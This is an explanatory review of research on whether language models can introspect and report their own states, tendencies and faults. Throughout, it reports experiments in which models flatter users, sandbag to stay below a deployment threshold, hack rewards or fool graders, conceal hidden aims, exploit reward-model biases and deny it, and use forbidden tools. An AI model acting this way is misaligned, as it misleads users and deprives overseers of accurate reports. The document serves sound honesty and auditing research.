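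A general alarm can still be useful for self-diagnosis, even if it doesn't identify what is wrong. But models often receive strange prompts, so if the alarm responds equally to strange prompts and internal faults, strange prompts will trigger most of its alerts.

An anomaly detector also needs a normal state to compare against. An injected vector stands out because it differs from the activations the model would otherwise compute for the same text. But a flaw acquired in training is part of the weights that produce the normal activations, so there may be no anomaly to detect.

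### Uncertainty and the pull towards "yes"

An injection could also change the model's answer without the model detecting anything. Macar and colleagues cite Godet's tests on a Mistral model, in which injection made "yes" more likely by a similar amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about whether 1 + 1 = 3. Zou and colleagues cite similar results by Hahami and colleagues.

A model could appear to detect a disturbance only because the disturbance confused it. Suppose a model is asked whether its internal state has been disturbed, and it is 99% sure that the answer is "no". If a disturbance makes it less sure of everything, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" move closer together, and the model answers "yes" more often.

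Lindsey's control questions are evidence against general confusion as the explanation, because the same vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to them. Lederman and Mahowald also found that on simple questions with an obvious "no" answer, injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no". General confusion also can't explain how a model picks the right word out of ten. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, models injected with random vectors of the same size scored below chance on this task.

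Uncertainty may still be part of what the detector responds to. Macar and colleagues found a direction that helps separate the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses, with words like "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. But a concept's position along this direction explained only about 31% of the variation in detection rates, while the activity of 4,500 features in later layers explained 62%.

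### How much should count as introspection?

Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Comșa and Shanahan propose a "thin" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and was caused by that state. According to Lindsey's paper, Song and colleagues object that this would include a model that learns about itself by reading its own transcript, as an outsider could. They therefore require that the model have privileged access to its internal states.

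Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which introspection in the strong sense requires representations that are about other representations. They point out that every answer a model gives depends on its hidden states. A model uses such states even to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection. They draw an analogy with computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

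Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, and its reports would have the right cause, but it wouldn't monitor its states as such. A true self-monitor could give identical answers, so accuracy alone can't show which kind of system produced them. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the model, and cite the work of Macar and colleagues as a first step.

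A lightweight notion is enough for self-diagnosis if the system has information about its fault and reports the fault reliably. The temperature sensor with a gold ingot finds its own error without representing anything about itself. The stronger notion matters if people want to infer from a model's success on one task that it can also report its other states. There is no reason to expect a threshold rule that detects large activations to also detect a habit of flattery.

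*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) studies which internal states a model can put into words. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a shared store of information that many mental processes, including speech, can use. If models have something similar, a state outside it could affect their behaviour without their being able to report it.

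### A harmful state that models don't report

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Adding it to the activations during a run made some fine-tuned models choose destructive actions, such as deleting a user's photographs. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) later asked whether models can report that the direction is active.

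He added the direction while Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B worked on neutral tasks. He then asked each model whether anything had changed and had it choose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional influence and nothing. In a comparison condition, the model was given the answer it had written with the direction added, but its activations were normal. If it named the state equally often in both conditions, it could have identified the state from the text alone.

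The models almost never named pain. Across the two smaller models, three wordings and four strengths, only Llama succeeded, in 4 of 120 trials at the highest strength with one wording. It did almost as well from the text alone, succeeding in 3 of 120 trials. Qwen2.5 32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference. At about the strength used in the earlier work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

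A probe on the activations nevertheless separated pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy at the point where the model was about to answer. The pain direction also had a strong and specific effect on behaviour. When Qwen2.5 32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction, compared with 16–29% with the sadness direction.

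"Pain" may not be the right name for this state. When Ferrara asked models to complete the phrase "I feel" with the direction active, their completions often included words like "guilty" and "worthless", but none of 160 mentioned physical pain. Not choosing "pain" might therefore have been reasonable. But a poor label can't explain why Qwen2.5 32B, without additional training, also reported no change all 17,640 times.

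Ferrara's models are smaller than those of Lederman and Mahowald, and prompts can matter a great deal. Macar and colleagues report that in a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. Ferrara asked in several other ways, including for free descriptions, but got no reports of pain beyond what the text revealed. Some other states, such as joy and calm, slightly affected the models' answers.

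### Training models to report their states

Training can close much of the gap between what a probe finds and what a model reports. Ferrara added a small set of trainable weights to his models and trained them on 80 tasks to report the injected state. The two smaller models then reported it correctly on all 40 new tasks. The text was the same for every state, so the models must have used their activations.

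Macar and colleagues made an even smaller change to Gemma. Using injections of 400 concepts, they trained a single list of numbers that they added to the model's activations at one layer. On 100 other concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points and the share of injections that the model both detected and named rose by 54.7, with no false positives. Such a small change probably can't create a new mechanism, so Gemma must already have had most of the mechanism for detecting and naming injections.

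The skill does not transfer to every kind of state. Rivera and Africa trained models that detected up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts, but Ferrara notes that this worked only when the new vectors were similar to those in training. When he trained models on some emotional states and tested them on others, they often reported that nothing had changed. Rivera and Africa's training also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

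A model trained to report an internal signal can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues showing that models may learn to report the signal from other information that correlates with it. Training on cases where researchers change the signal directly reduces this problem.

All these reports concern disturbances that researchers introduced. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that occur in normal use. He compares this to proprioception, people's sense of where their limbs are, because an outsider can check the answers. Some models divide each layer into many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In one task, the model has to say which expert it used for a particular word. The text doesn't show this, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random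 guess is right less than 0.4% of the time.

Each round of training changes the weights, and so changes the states the model is learning to report. Geiping argues that the correct answers should come from the current version of the model, because answers from an earlier version would teach it to guess from the text. He reports that models learned to describe several kinds of internal state without losing other abilities.

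One of these states is the entropy of the model's predictions. A model that reported it accurately could warn users when it was guessing, but not when it was consistently wrong. The training also depends on researchers being able to read the correct answer from the model's activations. They can do this for entropy and for the choice of expert, but not for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

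## Predicting and explaining one's own behaviour

Users are more likely to want to know how a model will behave, for instance whether it will give up a correct answer when they push back, than which expert it used for a word. Researchers can test a model's predictions about its own behaviour by running it and counting what it does, without reading its activations.

### Predicting the next answer

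*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. In one example, the model had to predict the second character of the response it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would answer "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". Asking for a property of the answer stops the model from simply completing the phrase. The model also had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

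Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could improve like this by learning patterns from the examples, without any access to itself. To check, Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

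| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, although GPT-4o was more capable. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had only a 0.8-point advantage in predicting itself.

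Two further results suggest that the models weren't just repeating their training examples. The training gave only a model's most likely answer to each prompt, yet Llama's predictions also reflected how often it gave less likely answers. Its average error on these frequencies fell from 23.0 points to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for a model trained on another's behaviour. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without including any questions about GPT-4o. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

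Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out what they would answer while processing the question and then reading off the second character. A different model that tried to predict the answer this way would get its own answer, which might not match. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on longer responses. When predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer, perhaps because a model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first token.

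The researchers acknowledge that a model's ability to predict its own answers has little practical use, since anyone can find out what a model would answer by asking it. It may not count as privileged access in Belinda Li's sense, because an outsider who could run Llama on the prompt would predict Llama's answer almost perfectly.

The advantage also disappeared when the researchers tested for an actual flaw. They trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer in response to a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Both beat the 50% that a simple guess would score, so Llama's tendency to give in was predictable, but Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting it.

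### Describing a trained-in tendency

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can describe their own tendencies even when nobody has described those tendencies to them. They fine-tuned one model to make risky choices, then asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". Another model, fine-tuned on examples of code with security holes, could state that the code it wrote was insecure.

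These answers are accurate, but they may not require introspection. Another model that read the same training examples might describe the tendency just as well. The model may also have learned during pre-training, before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it, to associate insecure code with people's statements about writing it.

A finding by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain through such links. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes of the options. For example, a model choosing a flat might give light three times as much weight as rent. The models could report their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, general knowledge about how people or AI systems choose would not have revealed them.

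A model's descriptions of itself can also reflect harmful changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on narrow material sometimes makes a model harmful much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models describe themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shift back after further training makes them safer. The shifts were strong in models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker and less consistent in those fine-tuned on code. The researchers recommend asking models about themselves during fine-tuning, but only as a supplement to tests of behaviour.

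A very small change to a model can produce this kind of self-description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, about the simplest trainable addition to a model's weights, is enough, and that adding a single list of numbers to the activations can reproduce the full behavioural effect. Wang and colleagues likewise trained only such a list and found that the model could describe its taste for risk. The same change therefore seems to affect both what the model chooses and what it says about its choices.

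### Comparing a model with its near-twin

GPT-4o might predict Llama's behaviour less well than Llama does because the two models work very differently. Llama's advantage would then come from similarity rather than introspection. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model almost identical to Llama.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison with 21 open models, including copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed in a single feature. To find a model's underlying preference, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

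$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked the model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly its answer favoured one over the other. If a model has access to its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

A model's answers generally fitted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they showed no extra fit to the model's own probabilities beyond what this similarity would predict. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 on the sentence pairs that the models disagreed about. The models mostly answered the grammar questions correctly, so they had evidently understood them. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result, even for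 strings of random words where neither answer was right.

This test is very strict because near-twins share most of their preferences, so a model with considerable self-knowledge could still describe its twin equally well. The low correlation within each model is therefore the stronger evidence against introspection. Song and colleagues also did not train their models in self-report, whereas Binder and colleagues found little self-prediction until they trained their models for it. Together, the two studies may show that models don't normally have this ability but can learn a limited form of it.

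### *Strangers to Themselves*

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a much larger test of whether models know how they tend to behave. One of its nine evaluations measured sycophancy. A model answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from a standard knowledge test, and whenever it was right, a user insisted that another option was correct. The researchers recorded how often the model abandoned its correct answers in each subject, then asked it how often it would do so.

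The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation, r, with the measured rates. A score of 1 means the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones, and 0 means no relationship. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. Identical predictions can't show where a model is more likely to fail, so the researchers gave them a score of 0. When Llama saw the exact questions, its score rose to 0.20. But the average behaviour of the other models predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a score of 0.37.

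The other evaluations covered factual knowledge, demographic bias, lying under pressure, choosing answers the model believed were wrong to earn more points, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's rules for a customer, transferring customers to human staff, and harmful acts such as blackmail in invented scenarios. Six of the study's twelve model entries were small or mid-size models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. The table gives averages across models and evaluations.

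| Source of the prediction | Information given | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same record of behaviour | 0.28 |
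| The model, about itself | Exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | Exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No questions asked | 0.53 |

The score of 0.24 probably doesn't reflect self-knowledge. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself, and the small difference could easily be chance. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did. Each model's predictions also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

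A model can't show knowledge of individual tendencies it doesn't have, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in each evaluation was specific to one model. The share was only about 4% for factual knowledge, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Yet the models' predictions of their own rule-breaking scored just 0.11, even when they saw how each conversation began. They did not see the rest, so part of the difficulty may have been predicting how the conversation would develop.

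The results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated with its behaviour at 0.12. Most of this correlation came from sycophancy and demographic bias. But a model could also produce it without self-knowledge, by noticing something about the questions that affects AI systems generally and that the average of the other models missed.

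Frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models on four evaluations suitable for comparison. The uncertainty ranges from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Reasoning helped some models predict their own behaviour from the exact items, but it also helped them predict the behaviour of AI agents in general.

### A flattering bias

The models consistently made more favourable predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant bad behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Seeing the exact items reduced this difference to 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had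 planned.

The models denied misconduct most firmly when the question made it explicit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would choose high-scoring wrong answers 75% of the time on average. When the question stated that this meant picking the wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%. In the test of forbidden tools, every model predicted 0% for every situation, and these predictions were 42 percentage points too low on average.

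Models that misreport their own behaviour could be concealing it rather than ignorant of it. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave six models a list of behaviours and asked only how many of them the model would show, then repeated the question without the behaviour of interest. The difference between the two totals indicates whether the model predicts that behaviour, without requiring it to say so directly. The totals contained no useful information about the models' behaviour, which suggests that reluctance to admit the behaviour openly was not the only cause of the inaccurate reports. Blandfort and Pawar say that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

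The models might also have recognised some evaluations as tests and behaved better than they would in ordinary use. Several frontier models never misbehaved on some evaluations, and the researchers had to exclude those results because there was no variation to predict. A prediction of 0% is correct for a model that really never misbehaves.

### Why the results can both be right

Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models, then tested how well the models predicted their next answer and how closely their self-reports matched their broader behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its broader behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3 30B's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, and its correlation from 0.13 to 0.20. The two abilities therefore seem to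 be largely separate.

They suggest an explanation but haven't tested it. When a model reads a prompt, its activations contain information about what it will answer, and training can teach it to report that information. But in any one conversation, the model doesn't compute how often it gives in to users across hundreds of them. That tendency exists only in how its weights respond to each situation, so its activations may contain no information about the tendency for it to report.

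A tendency that researchers have deliberately trained into a model may be an exception. Every training example pushes the model in the same direction, such as towards risk, and a single list of numbers can be enough to produce the change. That list also affects the model's activations when someone asks it to describe itself. Sycophancy in ordinary use is probably less simple, because it depends on the subject, the wording and the model's confidence. The tests also require different amounts of detail. A model can correctly describe itself as risk-seeking without being able to identify which risks it takes most often, but Blandfort and Pawar asked for that kind of pattern.

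Training can teach a model about a broader tendency in its behaviour if researchers measure that tendency first. Blandfort and Pawar measured each model's bias towards answering "yes" by comparing how often it affirmed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" and when it meant answering "no". They then fine-tuned the models on records of the models' own yes-or-no answers. On new categories of questions, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predictions and its measured bias rose from −0.17 to about 0.7. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, which made some of what they had learned out of date, and it did not consistently improve results on the other evaluations.

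If a flaw has not been measured, a model's statement that it would not misbehave gives little information about that model. Its developers would learn more by measuring a similar model or, if they can only ask questions, by asking about AI agents in general.

### Explaining a single answer

Users often ask a model why it gave an answer, and its explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced that answer. If a model's diagnosis followed the user's suggestion, as in Belinda Li's medical example, an explanation that listed the patient's symptoms instead could sound convincing and still be unfaithful.

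One way to check an explanation is to trace the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this for simple arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of its computation estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

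The model's explanation describes a valid way to add the numbers, but not the one it used. It probably learned this explanation from the many descriptions of addition in its training data. Its own method developed separately, as it learned to predict correct totals. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often explain their behaviour from general theories rather than by observing its causes.

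Researchers can also check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that suggests a particular option. If the model switches to the suggested option when given the hint, the hint very likely influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Anthropic researchers used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

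Leaving out a hint is a different failure from misdescribing addition. The hint is in the prompt, so the model can detect it without introspection. The model may fail to detect that the hint changed its answer, or it may have that information and not write it down. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, but it shows that readers can't rely on the written reasoning to reveal every important influence.

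Models may be able to learn to explain themselves more faithfully. Li reports that, in early experiments on three kinds of explanation, models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models could. Their advantage was greatest with few training examples. Such tests have to avoid questions that are too easy. When a model completes "Paris is the capital of", anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" influence the answer more than "the" does, so a model that gives this explanation may be guessing too.

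## Getting a model to report its faults

When a model's explanation leaves out a hint that changed its answer, the model may lack information about the hint's effect, or it may have that information and not report it. The remedy depends on which is true, because training a model to report its faults helps only if the model can detect them.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. To identify lies, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiple-choice questions in a neutral version and in a version where the user mentioned a plan to cause harm, which gave the model an incentive to answer wrongly. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version and wrongly in the other. Missing knowledge can't explain those wrong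 answers, because the model had shown that it could answer the questions.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured models' accuracy and honesty separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Lies are harder to identify in test models that researchers have trained to say something false. As Cooney, Africa and Irving explain in *Did you lie?*, a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of test models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models believed something other than what they said. A lie detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

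### Confessions

Reinforcement learning usually combines many qualities of an answer into one reward, so a model may earn more by hiding a shortcut than by admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the admission separately:

1. The model answers a request and earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities.
2. A further message asks it for a confession, which is a report on the answer it has just given.
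3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets another for the admission.

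OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model's reasoning included a note that its counts might not be exact, but the model still wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could mislead a grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

The scoring model isn't told which answers broke the rules, so a model could earn the reward with a convincing lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also work 50% of the time, but the model can support an honest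 confession by showing how the trick worked. If that convinces the scoring model more than 50% of the time, the honest confession earns more reward on average.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, to score both answers and confessions. During training, the model got better at fooling the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it admitted almost every time it had missed a required word count.

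The argument works best when the model confesses to a specific fault. A commenter in the online discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* points out that if the model reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the whole answer. The commenter expects confessions to help with early, fairly capable systems but much less with systems far beyond human ability.

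### What the misses reveal

OpenAI reports an average false-negative figure of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the share of all cases in which the model broke a rule and did not confess. It is not the share of violations that the confessions missed, which depends on how common violations were:

$$\text{share of violations missed} = \frac{\text{share of cases violated and not confessed}}{\text{share of cases violated}}$$

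For example, if the model broke a rule in 200 of 1,000 cases, 4.4% would mean 44 unconfessed violations, or 22% of its violations. If it broke a rule in 800 cases, the same 44 would be 5.5%.

OpenAI found that almost all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise report that models are less likely to confess a violation caused by confusion than an intentional one. Rewarding honesty can't fix such a miss, because the model is already reporting the result of its own check.

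Confessions can also describe an action without giving the reason for it. In one test, the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that its confessions seemed to get worse on this test after training. In most of the confessions that appeared to fail, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit.

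Samuel Marks, whose group at Anthropic studies similar methods, doubts that confession training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined the untrained model's misses. If there were no lies to remove, the training probably improved the confessions in some other way, such as making them more thorough. Marks would prefer a test in which the untrained model lies when asked to confess. The weak-judge experiment doesn't resolve the question either, because it had no comparison model that learned the same trick without confession training. OpenAI's researchers expect such a model's confessions would not have improved, but Marks suspects they might have.

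More thorough confessions would still be useful, but they may require no special access to the model's workings, since anyone can check some things, such as a letter's word count, from the text alone. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on the activations it computed while answering, but they have not yet tested whether it reports on its own answers more accurately than on another model's. They also warn that a model may answer the report's questions honestly but omit problems nobody thought to ask about.

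### Practice in admitting errors

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model that learns to admit simple mistakes will also admit something more serious. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a false answer and admitted it when asked. In the other half, it gave a true answer and confirmed it.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden aim. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though those flights were far more expensive. The prompt told the model to keep the aim confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden aim and, if so, what it was.

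They scored the yes-or-no answers with F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that never detects anything scores 0. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim and scored 0. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.98 and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its aim, depending on the task. The training changed what the model reported but left it just as able to carry out the hidden aims.

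The method relied on the model's own beliefs. When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions, and not on the false answers before them, most of the benefit disappeared. They also tried questions so hard that GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call those answers false gave little benefit, while training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, worked much better. The model seems to have learned to report what it believes, so the training doesn't help it report errors that it believes are true.

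Chloe Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test required little self-knowledge, because the hidden aim was written in the prompt. A model might not be able to report an aim it acquired in training. The fine-tuned model also obeyed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones only 61% of the time, down from 72%, so it may have revealed some secrets because it had become less obedient rather than more honest. The researchers consider this unlikely to be the main cause.

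General honesty training has smaller effects when the tests are more varied. Wang and colleagues used five settings, including models fine-tuned to conceal a goal or a secret rule, and allowed no training examples from those settings. Their best fine-tuning method raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Models asked to judge whether their own statements were true separated lies from honest statements with an average AUROC of 0.82, and a version fine-tuned for honesty reached 0.88.

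Training a model to answer "did you lie?" may not help much with unfamiliar lies. In a study by Anthropic, this training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it covered, but models scored only about 0.70–0.75 on other types.

### A separate reviewer in the same model

Training a model to be honest can alter its ordinary behaviour, as the loss of obedience shows. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The model answers with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and ask the model to review its answer and end with a verdict of pass or fail. The user never sees this review, and it can't affect the answer.

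The researchers needed training reviews containing information that the answer alone didn't reveal. They had the model do the same task under a neutral prompt and under one that encouraged a fault, such as flattery. They gave both prompts and both answers to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the review that the adapter was trained to produce.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with planted faults. Its makers had invented biases for a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and had taught Llama to exploit them and deny doing so. One bias favoured answers that gave the population of every country they mentioned. Half the answers in the test exploited a bias.

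| Reviewer | Exploiting answers failed | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, no adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Test model, adapter on for answer and review | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Test model, adapter on for review only | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The original Llama wasn't trained to review answers, so its lower score doesn't prove that the test model had privileged access. The content of the reviews is better evidence, because they often named the particular bias that the answer exploited. The biases were fictional and none appeared in the adapter's training examples, so the information must have come from the test model's earlier training. But that training included documents describing the biases, so the model may have reread its answer and recognised a bias it had learned about, without detecting what had caused the answer.

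The last two rows also make it less likely that the reviewer depends on the model's original activations. When the adapter is on only for the review, the reviewer works from the activations the model computed while answering. If the adapter is on throughout, the model reprocesses the answer with altered weights, which changes the activations. Keeping the adapter on throughout worked better, and it also had higher overall accuracy in another version of the training, which used the test model's own answers.

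A reviewer this accurate could still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If only 1% of answers exploited a bias, the best reviewer would be right about 17% of the time when it marked an answer as failing.

The reviewer usually detected types of misconduct that its training hadn't covered, but it was very poor at detecting invented statistics unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model that flatters or cheats has information that it is acting against the user's interests, but that it may invent a figure without any internal information that the figure is false. This fits OpenAI's finding about confused models, though neither study looked inside the model to check whether the information was missing. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attempts to create an alternative honest personality did worse than simpler prompting and fine-tuning, so Dietz and colleagues'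 success may depend on their design or the model they tested.

### Introspection adapters

Training a model to describe its own flaws requires correct descriptions, which nobody has for most natural flaws. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Introspection Adapters* by planting known behaviours. From one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, they made 682 fine-tuned versions in eight categories. One version mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, and another added mistakes when asked to correct spelling. Others always chose the cheapest home, played down fire risks or answered mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. Some were harmless, such as one that acted as a medical expert who emphasised safety.

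The researchers then trained a single adapter to make these versions describe themselves. For the main tests, they left out one or two of the eight categories. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that plants behaviour i, and A the adapter, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is a question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, y is the correct description of behaviour i, and ⊕ means adding a change to the model. The loss is the average of −log p over all the versions and questions, where p is the probability a version assigns to the correct description. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Training changes only A, so the planted behaviours stay as they are.

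A second stage trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over plausible but false ones, using direct preference optimisation on versions the researchers had held back.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and have learned not to admit them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, which happened 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads activations.

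The adapter worked less well on the kind of bias-exploiting Llama that Dietz and colleagues used, which had many related faults. In reply to 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. Its replies never mentioned the aim that connected these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model. Dietz and colleagues' reviewer mentioned the reward model when explaining individual answers, so the information was probably present and the adapter failed to elicit it.

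Developers often want to find flaws in the original model, not just those added by later fine-tuning. This is harder because every version in the training set shares the original model's flaws, and none of the training descriptions mention them. To test whether an adapter could still reveal such flaws, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as starting points and trained new adapters on versions of each with other behaviours. Only 8% and 10% of replies described the behaviours the models had started with, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter. Even 8% is an improvement on direct questioning without an adapter, which had produced no admissions, but a model's natural flaws are more like the behaviours that were present from the start.

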